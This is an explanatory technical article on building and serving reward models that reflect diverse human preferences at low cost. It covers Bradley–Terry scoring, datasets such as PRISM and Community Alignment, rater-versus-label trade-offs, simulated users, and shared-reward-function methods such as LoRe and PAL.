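# Training and serving reward models for diverse human preferences at low cost

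## What a plural reward model is and where its costs arise

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer. Developers train it to agree with human choices between answers, then use it to turn a language model, which has learnt to continue text, into an assistant whose replies people like. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then writes new answers for the reward model to score. A learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler use, best-of-N, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

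A reward model stands in for human judges during training, because people cannot rate millions of answers by hand. Most reward models learn one score to represent everybody's judgement. A plural reward model can score the same answer differently for different people, groups or stated preferences. With unlimited money, anyone could build one by training a separate model for every person. The difficulty is getting most of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost.

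### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. To get from pairs to scores, most work in the field assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers y to a rival answer y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

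Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = − Σ log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

over all the pairs. If the chosen answer leads by one point, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if it trails by one point, the pair adds 1.31.

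The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that scores of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. They also found that their method learnt scores on very different scales for different users. So if one user's score is 7 and another's is 5, we cannot tell which user is better served.

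The single-reward baseline is one Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everyone's pooled choices. Any plural model has to outperform it to justify the extra cost.

### Inside the model

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a large pretrained language model, called the backbone, and remove the part that predicts the next word. The backbone converts a prompt and an answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents them together. A scoring head then converts the embedding into a score. The simplest head is linear, which means it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results.

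*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) both use embeddings of 4,096 numbers from a pretrained reward model, so a linear head on such an embedding has 4,096 weights. The backbone in the second paper has 8 billion parameters. Both papers keep the backbone frozen, which saves a lot of computation because the embeddings never change. The backbone needs to process each answer only once, and fitting the head is then little more than a logistic regression on the differences between embeddings.

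However, a head can only use what the embedding already contains. If the backbone barely represents dry humour, no choice of the head's 4,096 weights will reward it. The backbone itself then has to change. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter does this with few trainable weights, by adding a low-rank update to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, which has 16.8 million weights, the update is the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer than W. The adapter's rank here is 8, and a larger rank allows richer changes but makes the adapter proportionally larger.

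### What one score does to a divided public

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simple example. A subjective question has two possible answers; 51% of users prefer the first and 49% the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of them dissatisfied every time, or it can pick at random in proportion to the preferences, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

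The Bradley–Terry loss pushes towards the first option indirectly. The score difference that best fits a 51/49 split is log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, which is nearly a tie. But best-of-N returns the higher-scoring answer however small the difference, so it always picks the one that 51% prefer.

A near tie is also ambiguous. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observe that a Bradley–Terry model can only register disagreement by shrinking the margin between two answers. The same margin of 0.04 would result if everyone were close to indifferent. Barreto and colleagues' analysis shows how much these situations differ. Let p be the chance that a particular user prefers the first answer. A system that must choose before it knows the user can satisfy at most max(average p, 1 − average p) of the requests. A system that chooses afterwards can satisfy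 the average of max(p, 1 − p), which is never lower. Knowing the user raises the figure from 51% to 100% if the public consists of two firm camps, but leaves it at 51% if everyone wavers at p = 0.51.

The case for a plural model rests on stable disagreement between people rather than inconsistency within each person. People do differ in what they say they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded 1,500 open-ended descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Some respondents asked for human-like behaviour and others for the opposite. Stated wishes alone cannot show whether such differences appear in choices between two particular answers strongly enough for a model to learn them.

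### Four things a plural model can represent

The word "plural" covers four rather different targets, and they differ in the labels they need.

The most ambitious plural reward models target individuals, with a separate score for each user, so their developers need to know which choices came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues consider this a light requirement, since an anonymous rater number is enough. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by how they personalize the model. Some feed a user's past choices or a description of the user into one shared model; others give each user some parameters of their own. Both kinds must handle seen users, whose choices were used in training, and unseen users, who arrive later with a few choices of their own.

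Learning one score for each group, such as a country, an age band or a cluster of like-minded people, costs less than learning one for each person, because there are fewer scores to fit and group members pool their labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Mahbub et al., 2026) lists several such methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, which builds the priorities of the worst-served group into training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) objects that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that groups narrow enough to be homogeneous soon have too little data.

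A model can also score named attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty or brevity, and let each user weight them. Someone in a hurry might put 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on brevity. Because the labels describe answers rather than people, one dataset serves everybody, and a new user who can state their weights doesn't have to label anything. Many users can't state their weights, but *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) mentions that Adams and colleagues infer a person's profile over fine-grained attributes from a few examples. A deeper problem is that people may mean different things by the same label. Among people who asked for truthfulness, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. A single honesty score would average these preferences together.

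The last target is the spread of opinion, without any record of who holds which view. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the basic idea, distributional preference learning, as replacing each answer's single score with a distribution over scores. Fang and colleagues put two linear heads on a shared backbone, one for the mean score and one for its variance. Preference pairs alone cannot determine these values, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore add two coarse quality labels per answer, one for whether it is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold, and prove that two such thresholds are enough. Halpern and colleagues instead fit a small set of weighted reward functions, so that the weighted share of functions favouring an answer matches the share of annotators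 who favour it. For the 51/49 question, two functions with weights 0.51 and 0.49 would be enough. They prove that the number of functions needed grows only as one over the tolerated error, however many annotators there are.

A reward model that predicts the spread of preferences represents the 49% minority as well as the majority, and it doesn't need rater IDs. However, it doesn't identify which group a user belongs to. A system can use it to decide when to offer both answers or vary them, but not to pick the right one for a given user.

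### Four costs

Every method has four costs: the human comparisons needed for training and for each new user, the compute to train the model, the storage for each user, and the compute to score each answer. Scoring compute grows quickly because best-of-16 sampling, for example, requires sixteen scores for every reply.

The cost of labels is easy to underestimate. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains ratings by 1,500 people, who earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Their wages came to about £15,750, before any platform fees, for a median of 19 comparisons per person.

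The naive plan is to train a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model for each user. At two bytes per parameter, one model takes 16 GB, so models for 1,000 users take 16 TB. Training them takes 1,000 runs, each fitting 8 billion parameters to a few dozen choices, and Cai and colleagues warn that separate models overfit under such conditions. At serving time, the system must load a user's model before it can score anything.

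Storage falls steeply as the personal part of the model shrinks. The adapter in this table has rank 8 and is applied to 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, two in each of 32 layers. All figures are calculated at two bytes per number.

| Kept for each user | Numbers | One user | 1,000 users | One million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 16 TB | 16,000 TB |
| LoRA adapter | 4.2 million | 8.4 MB | 8.4 GB | 8.4 TB |
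| Linear scoring head | 4,096 | 8.2 kB | 8.2 MB | 8.2 GB |
| Weights on eight shared reward functions | 8 | 16 bytes | 16 kB | 16 MB |

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) rules out even the second row, on the grounds that nobody can gather enough data or store adapter weights for every user. The shortage of data is the stronger reason. Adapters for a million users would fit on a handful of disks, but it is hard to fit 4.2 million numbers to one person's nineteen comparisons. That difficulty is the main reason to look for methods that estimate only a few numbers from each user's choices.

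The compute per score also rises sharply when users have personal adapters. With a frozen, shared backbone, one pass over an answer produces an embedding that serves every user. That pass takes roughly 8 billion multiplications per token (a word or piece of a word), while each additional user's score takes 4,096. A personal adapter changes the embedding, so scoring the same answer for another user takes another full pass.

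### The data behind the experiments

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from five data sources. Three record the choices of real people, and two use simulated users.

PRISM covers the most countries. Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers born in 75 countries and had them converse with 21 language models, on any topic, on their values or on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider, stored as a score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, which researchers convert into preference pairs by comparing the ratings. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people almost never rated the same answers, so PRISM can't be used to detect a 51/49 split in preferences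 between two answers.

Reddit TLDR, by contrast, has few labellers and many labels from each. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired the labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 93,000 pairs for training and 86,000 for validation. The researchers defined a good summary themselves and hired the labellers to apply that definition, so when two labellers disagree, one of them may be wrong. Disagreement in this dataset is therefore weaker evidence of differing taste than disagreement in PRISM.

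Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built Community Alignment partly to fill such gaps. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Each time they picked the best of four answers, which yields three preference pairs, since the winner beats each of the others. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so here the splits are visible. (The same paper reports a survey of 15,000 people. That was a separate study, and its participants are not the dataset's annotators.)

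PersonalLLM uses simulated users instead of collecting human choices. Zollo and colleagues took 10,402 prompts, collected eight good answers to each from leading models of the time, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a random set of ten weights, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. Experimenters can draw any number of users and any number of labels for each; *PAFO* (2026), for instance, uses 100 users with 20 labels each. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble people. Methods with shared reward functions also assume that each user's score is a weighted sum of common scores, so they start with an advantage on this dataset that they may not have with real people.

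The UltraFeedback variants are even more artificial. In the original UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers for instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues used these scores to simulate two users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest answer. They also made a version with four users, one per attribute. In both versions, they removed the pairs on which all users agree. With two users, any single score must therefore be right for one user and wrong for the other on every remaining pair. As a result, held-out accuracy, the share of pairs outside the fitting data on which a model picks the answer the user chose, was only 49.8% for the single-reward baseline on a small GPT-2 backbone and 49.6% for a model of the spread of opinion. Their own user-aware method reached 74.7%. The 25-point gap shows that the method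 can tell the two users apart, but it is far larger than the gain to expect among real people, who agree on a good deal.

| Dataset | Who chose | People and labels per person | One use in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people | 1,500 people, median 19 comparisons | Cai and colleagues: 1,287 people, about six conversations each |
| Reddit TLDR | Real hired labellers | 40 people with 50 labels or more, about 4,000 each | Bose and colleagues: 100 or 150 labels per seen user, 50 per unseen user |
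| Community Alignment | Real people | 3,603 people, median 67 comparisons | Eldagla and colleagues: 200 people, median 225 preference pairs |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | Set by the experimenter | Bose and colleagues: 1,000 seen users with 45 labels, 1,000 unseen with 9 |
| UltraFeedback variants | Simulated users | Two or four users, labels set by the experimenter | Poddar and colleagues: two to eight past choices to identify a user |

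## Collecting preference labels on a limited budget

PRISM paid about £15,750 in wages for 27,172 comparisons, or 58p each. At that rate, 10,000 labels would cost £5,800. Before collecting labels, developers decide what to record with each choice, how many people to hire and which answers to show them. These decisions affect how much a plural reward model can learn from a given budget. Some developers avoid most of the wage cost by using a language model to simulate the users.

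### What to record with each label

An anonymous rater number is the one indispensable item to record with each label. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers already have this information when they collect the labels, so keeping it costs almost nothing, but nobody can reconstruct it later. According to Zhang and colleagues, the older HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators but does not separate them by annotator. Without that separation, nobody can use the dataset to fit a score for each person.

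Anonymous labels are also a problem for developers who only want the population's average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous choices cannot determine it. Suppose nine in ten people prefer the first of two answers by 0.22 points, and the tenth prefers the second by 10 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer wins half of all comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Yet the average score difference is −0.8 in the divided population and 0 in the indifferent one. If each label had a rater ID and each person gave several labels, developers could see that the same tenth of raters reject this kind of answer every time.

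Forcing people to choose between two answers hides ties, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people and when the forced choice causes it. Adding a "no preference" button would be an inexpensive precaution. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone may not be enough to distinguish subpopulations, which is a reason to ask people to choose among three or more answers.

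Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a comparison doesn't record why the person chose an answer, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they were judging for themselves or for the public good. Community Alignment provides some of this information through written explanations for 44% of its comparisons. Explanations take annotators' time, so collecting them leaves less of the budget for further labels.

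### What a majority verdict removes

Some projects ask several people about each item and keep only the majority label. This discards the minority votes and makes the majority look larger than it is. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a panel of three picks it 78% of the time and a panel of nine picks it 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would learn a margin of 0.85 points from the individual votes, but 2.2 points from the majority labels of nine-person panels.

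In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined where annotators disagree in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, the annotators were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so they all objected to the post but disagreed about whether it was hate speech.

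The annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions. When two annotators labeled one of these posts differently, their highlighted words overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This looks more like a difference in thresholds than careless reading. But with only three votes per post, Muhumuza and colleagues could not rule out that a lone dissenter had made a mistake.

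They then trained three classifiers on BERT, a small language model from 2018:

| Trained on | Accuracy on undisputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% |
| Proportions of votes | 80% | 58% |
| Individual votes, with one scoring head for each of 106 annotators | 83% | 55% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed at the labelling stage, because no training method recovered the disputed cases. Individual votes should be tested more fairly than they were here. The researchers averaged the 106 heads' outputs before scoring them, which they acknowledge amounts to another vote, whereas a plural model would use the head that belongs to the user in question. They also scored each post against a single reference label, so a head that correctly reproduced a dissenter's view counted as wrong.

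The study did not test any reward models, so it bears on them only indirectly. HH and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so there are no votes to combine. The averaging happens later, when developers fit one score to everyone's choices. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) provides closer evidence. It compares how different ways of combining ratings, from consensus to methods that preserve disagreement, affect the behaviour of aligned language models. The choice of method can change what a model learns, according to the summary of that work in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

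Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants judge answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who marked every answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each approved by two or more judges, so keeping only one answer would discard another that had majority support.

That figure is less striking given that participants approved 65% of all the answers they saw. If every judgement had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The result therefore shows that several answers are often good enough, but it doesn't show that different groups favour different ones. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a reward model can give two acceptable answers equally high scores. Other acceptable answers are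 lost when labellers must name one winner, or when best-of-N returns only the top answer.

### Many raters or many labels from each

With a fixed number of labels to buy, developers can hire many people briefly or a few people for longer. Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice by asking how far a model's loss on the collected labels can stray from its loss over the whole population. For a given model, their Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

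|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1 / 3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

The terms are as follows:

- The training loss is the average loss over the collected labels, and the true loss is the average over the population from which the raters come. Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale the loss so that it lies between 0 and 1.
- m is the number of raters, and n is the number of labels from each, so the budget is m × n labels.
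- δ is the failure probability, the chance that an unlucky sample breaks the bound.
- W is the within-rater variance: how much the loss varies from one label to the next for the same person, averaged over people.
- B is the between-rater variance: how much the average loss differs from person to person. It is large when the model fits some people well and others badly.

With a budget of 10,000 labels, δ = 0.05, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, g is ln 40, or about 3.69. If 10,000 raters give one label each, W/n + B is 0.05, the square root is about 182, and the bound is (3.69 + 182) / 30,000, or about 0.006. If 100 raters give 100 labels each, W/n + B falls to 0.0104, but the number of raters, m, is a hundred times smaller, and the bound rises to about 0.043.

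| Raters | Labels from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

The last row shows why extra labels cannot make up for having too few raters. In the formula, n divides W but not B. More labels from the same hundred raters measure more precisely how well the model fits those raters, but they give no information about anyone else. If those hundred happen to be unusually easy to please, the training loss will understate the loss for the wider population, however many labels they provide.

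With the same assumed variances, the bound is 0.084 for 40 Reddit TLDR labellers with 4,000 labels each. It is 0.009 for PRISM, which has about a sixth as many comparisons but from 1,500 people.

Barreto and colleagues note that one label per rater minimises the bound for a fixed number of labels, but accept that this may not be feasible. Recruiting and training each new rater also costs money. If this costs as much as c labels, the main term of the bound is smallest at about n = √(c·W/B) labels per rater. With the variances above and a recruitment cost of nine labels, the best number is six.

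Even six may be too few for a plural model. The bound concerns the gap between training loss and true loss, so it indicates whether developers can trust their training results but not how well they know any one person's tastes. Estimating a person's weights still takes several labels from that person, because a single choice between two answers fits a wide range of weights. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, a model that had already learnt its shared reward functions needed 10 labels from a new user to predict about 70% of that user's choices, and it did somewhat better with 30. Choosing the questions carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. A sensible plan is therefore to hire as many people as the budget allows while still collecting a minimum of perhaps 10 to 30 labels from each.

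Two assumptions limit the bound further. The first is that the raters are a random sample of the people the system will serve, so 10,000 raters from one country would not make the result reliable for another. The second is that the model is fixed in advance. For a model chosen because it fits the training labels, Barreto and colleagues prove a looser bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models considered. The roles of m and n are the same in both bounds.

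### Showing people answers that differ

A rater can reveal a preference only if the candidate replies differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the labels can't show this difference.

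Developers usually produce candidate answers by sampling several times from a language model, with a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models this way on everyday prompts. They classified the answers along two dimensions from global values research: traditional versus secular-rational, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that reflected survival values. Changing the temperature did not reliably broaden the range of values, since different wording can express the same values.

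The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. A prompt asks one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. At those rates, about 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons would offer raters a traditional answer, instead of 1,500, for the same wages.

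To test whether negatively correlated sampling helps training, Zhang and colleagues built three versions of the PRISM data with the same user prompts. The first had ordinary samples from a single Llama model, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had answers from the same Llama model, prompted to produce negatively correlated samples. They then used each version to try to train language models towards each of the four values. Models trained on the negatively correlated samples beat the original model about 70–90% of the time, while those trained on either of the other versions won only about half the time, no better than chance.

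In this comparison, GPT-4o rather than people chose the preferred answers according to the target value, then judged the finished models by the same standard. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, it was right 86% of the time for one dimension and 78% for the other. The experiment shows that varied answers make a known preference learnable, but not that they lead to models that serve real users better. Whether per-user models predict people's choices better on Community Alignment is a separate question.

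For the opening turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. Including an ordinary answer is sensible because people will mostly see ordinary answers when the system is in use, and a model trained only on answers that differ sharply might learn little about small differences. The prompt also introduces a bias, since asking for diverse values may produce few differences in length, humour or tone.

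Developers must also decide how many people should see the same prompt. In Community Alignment, at least 11% of comparisons come from shared prompts with ten or more annotators each. Ten votes can distinguish an even split from near-unanimity but not from a 60/40 split, because the standard error is about 16 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

### Simulated users as a substitute

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) replaced human labellers with language models to generate 1.378 million preference examples. Collecting that many from people would have cost about £800,000 at PRISM's rate per comparison. A training run took eight hours on eight GPUs, and all the experiments together took about 4,000 GPU-hours. The resulting model uses a few of a user's past choices to tailor its answers to that user.

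For general questions, they created 1,500 fictional people from combinations of age, region and gender. A language model first listed different viewpoints on each question and then wrote an answer from each, so that the candidates would differ. Another model chose between the answers on behalf of each fictional person. Short descriptions often didn't settle the choice, so someone with no stated diet might prefer a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. In these cases, the model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description to keep later choices consistent with it. The average uncertainty of a choice fell from that of a 66/34 split to that of a 97/3 split.

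This consistency makes the data easier to learn from, but also less like real labels. Singh and colleagues discarded pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed the choice, and regenerated data when the fictional users disagreed too much. The designers of a simulation thus decide how much the simulated users disagree and how steadily they hold their views, which a plural reward model is supposed to learn from real people. In terms of Barreto and colleagues' bound, more simulated raters bring the training loss closer to the true loss for the simulated population, but that population may differ from the real one.

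Singh and colleagues tested their model with real people, which is rare in this field. Fifty participants each labelled nine pairs, then compared personalised answers with a baseline's answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same data 72% of the time. Most of the questions asked for recommendations, and the researchers matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints.

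These results show that training on simulated preferences can produce answers real people like, but they do not isolate the benefit of personalisation, because neither baseline was trained on everyone's pooled preferences. In the tests with simulated users, a model trained on pooled preferences, with no information about the individual, beat the original model 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the personalised model. Some or even most of the 68% win rate among real people could therefore come from preference training in general. A fairer human test would compare the personalised model with one trained on pooled preferences.

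Singh and colleagues also report 82.8% accuracy on held-out PRISM choices, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on pooled preferences. They appear to have trained on PRISM's own labels, so the result is evidence for their method rather than for training on simulated data.

Simulated users are most useful before any real labels exist. Singh and colleagues suggest training on them first, then fine-tuning on real preferences as they arrive. A developer can then spend the labeling budget on a broad pool of human raters, but has to keep some of their labels out of training, because real choices are needed to check whether simulated users disagree in the same ways as actual users.

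## Fitting shared reward functions with a few weights per user

After collecting labels, developers have to turn a few choices from each of many people into a way to score responses for each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that fitting a separate reward model to each user predicted choices poorly, because each model could learn nothing from other users. The main low-cost design instead learns a small set of shared reward functions from everyone's choices and uses each user's own choices to weight those functions for that user.

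Recommender systems have long worked this way, treating ratings as a table of users by films and assuming that a few underlying tastes explain most of the ratings. Bose and colleagues point out that such a table for a language model would need a column for every possible prompt and answer, which is far too many. Their shared functions therefore compute scores from the embedding, so they can also score answers that nobody has rated.

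### The procedure

The cheapest version has four steps:

1. Run the frozen backbone once on each labelled answer, together with its prompt, and store the embedding. An embedding of 4,096 numbers takes 8.2 kB, so all 68,371 answers in PRISM take about 560 MB.
2. Choose the rank K, which is the number of shared reward functions, and give each function its own vector of 4,096 weights, a_k. The function's score for an answer is φ_k(x, y) = a_k · e(x, y), where e(x, y) is the embedding.
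3. Give each user u a list of K user weights, w_u1 to w_uK. The user's score for an answer is

   r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

4. Adjust the functions and the user weights together to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over all users:

   loss = − Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ log σ( r_u(x, chosen answer) − r_u(x, rejected answer) ),

   where the inner sum runs over the n_u preference pairs from user u.

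Bose and colleagues divide by n_u, which gives every user the same influence on the shared functions. Eldagla and colleagues pool the pairs instead, so a person with 200 pairs counts ten times as much as a person with 20. Pooling makes fuller use of the data, but it gives the most active raters the most influence over what the functions measure.

With K = 8, the shared functions have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights in total, and each user adds 8. A model for 1,000 users therefore has 40,768 weights to fit, compared with 4.1 million for 1,000 separate linear heads. Scoring also takes little compute, because once the system has the eight shared scores for an answer, each additional user's score takes eight multiplications.

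The loss multiplies two sets of unknowns, the parameters of the shared reward functions and the users' weights, so fitting both is harder than ordinary logistic regression. But with either set fixed, fitting the other is a logistic regression. Some implementations alternate between the two sets, and others update both at once by gradient descent.

Bose and colleagues chose K from values between 2 and 50 by checking accuracy on validation data. A model with a very small K cannot represent much disagreement among raters. Barreto and colleagues warn that a very large K may in effect give each rater a separate reward model, which the design was meant to avoid.

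A small model can still overfit. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM experiment, 643 seen users supplied about 2,500 examples, fewer than four per user, while even two shared functions have 8,192 weights. Eldagla and colleagues ran the released LoRe code on Community Alignment after correcting a data-preparation bug that puts LoRe's published accuracy figures in doubt. LoRe ranked 99.5% of the training pairs correctly but only 61% of the held-out pairs. Their own version, which adds a penalty on large reward weights, scored 72.5% on the training pairs and 67% on the held-out pairs, and they attribute the difference to the penalty. The penalty is therefore worth tuning at least as carefully as the rank.

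### An example with brevity and warmth

Suppose there are two shared reward functions, one for brevity and one for warmth. Of two answers to the same prompt, the shorter scores 0.6 higher on brevity and 0.6 lower on warmth, a difference of (0.6, −0.6). Ana's weights are (2, 0.5) and Ben's are (0.5, 2).

For Ana, the short answer leads by 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 points, so she has a 71% chance of choosing it. For Ben, it trails by 0.9 points, so his chance is 29%. Averaging their weights gives (1.25, 1.25), which makes the difference zero and the chance 50%. The averaged model is therefore no better than guessing for this pair, although both users have clear preferences.

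In another pair, one answer scores 0.6 higher on brevity and 0.4 higher on warmth. Ana chooses it 80% of the time and Ben 75%, and the averaged weights predict 78%, so the average does almost as well as the personal weights. User weights mainly help on pairs where the shared functions rank the two answers differently, so the gain on any dataset depends on how common such pairs are.

Suppose that during training Ana chooses the short answer from the original pair. The model gave that choice a 71% chance, so the remaining error is 0.29. A gradient step of size 1 changes her weights by 0.29 × (0.6, −0.6), from (2, 0.5) to about (2.17, 0.33). Her choice also changes the functions in proportion to her weights, so the brevity function changes four times as much as the warmth function. Over many choices, each function comes to reflect the preferences shared by users who weight it heavily, without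 anyone having to name brevity or warmth or label answers for either trait.

### LoRe, reward-feature models and PAL

Several groups developed versions of this design at about the same time. The versions differ mainly in what values the user weights can take and what those weights combine.

In LoRe, each user's weights must be zero or more and add up to one. Ana's weights become (0.8, 0.2) and Ben's (0.2, 0.8), and multiplying the functions by 2.5 keeps the predictions the same. The user with the strongest possible preference for brevity has weights (1, 0) and chooses the short answer 82% of the time. Under this restriction, the model cannot use these two functions to represent a user with a stronger preference than that, or one who dislikes both brevity and warmth.

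Bose and colleagues use linear reward functions in their experiments, but they also describe two more flexible options, a small neural network on top of the embeddings or LoRA adapters inside the backbone. The network can still be trained on stored embeddings, which saves computation, but training adapters changes the embeddings, so they have to be recomputed throughout training.

In their reward-feature models, Barreto and colleagues call the shared reward functions "features" and allow any weights, positive or negative. They also train the whole backbone along with the features and freeze it only when new users arrive. This takes much more compute than fitting linear functions to stored embeddings, but the backbone can learn to represent traits that it previously didn't. Adapting to a new user still takes little compute, since only that user's weights change.

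Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from a different picture of preference, the ideal point model, which dates from 1950. Each user has an ideal answer in mind and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. In the version called PAL-A, the score is

r_u(x, y) = − ‖ f(e(x, y)) − f(w_u1 p_1 + … + w_uK p_K) ‖²,

where p_1 to p_K are shared prototype ideal points, f is a learned map, and the user weights are again non-negative and sum to one. Training fits f and the prototypes to everyone's choices, and each user's weights to that user's choices.

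A distance-based reward function can easily express a preference for a moderate amount of something. If one prototype is a 100-word answer and another is a 300-word answer, a user with equal weights on both has an ideal of 200 words and prefers that length to either extreme. A function that only rises or only falls with length cannot produce this preference.

However, PAL is more similar to LoRe than it looks. Chen and colleagues show that when f is linear, the difference between two answers' scores is the sum of a quadratic part that is the same for all users and a linear part that depends on the user's weights. Linear PAL-A therefore makes the same predictions as LoRe's weighted sum when LoRe's K functions each measure closeness to one prototype. In the length example, averaging the two closeness scores also ranks 200 words highest. The two methods' predictions differ only when f is nonlinear.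 A second version, PAL-B, compares answers with a target that depends on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues note that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula.

| | LoRe | Reward-feature model | PAL-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| User weights | Non-negative, sum to one | Any numbers | Non-negative, sum to one |
| What the weights combine | K scores | K scores | K ideal points |
| Backbone in the experiments | Frozen | Trained, then frozen for new users | Frozen or trained |
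| Users it cannot represent | Those outside every mixture of the K functions | Those who care about a trait that no feature captures | Those whose ideal lies outside every mixture of the prototypes |

With prototypes at 100 and 300 words, the model can't represent a user whose ideal length is 500 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, the last in the table, and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users appear.

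In theory, sharing reward functions reduces the number of labels needed from each user. For linear PAL-A, the number of comparisons needed per user grows with K, the number of prototypes, rather than with D, the number of embedding dimensions. This is a very large saving when K = 8 and D = 4,096. However, the result assumes randomly drawn answers and on the order of D² seen users, which is 16.8 million here. PRISM has only 1,500 people, so the theorem supports the general idea but doesn't guarantee good results on a dataset of that size.

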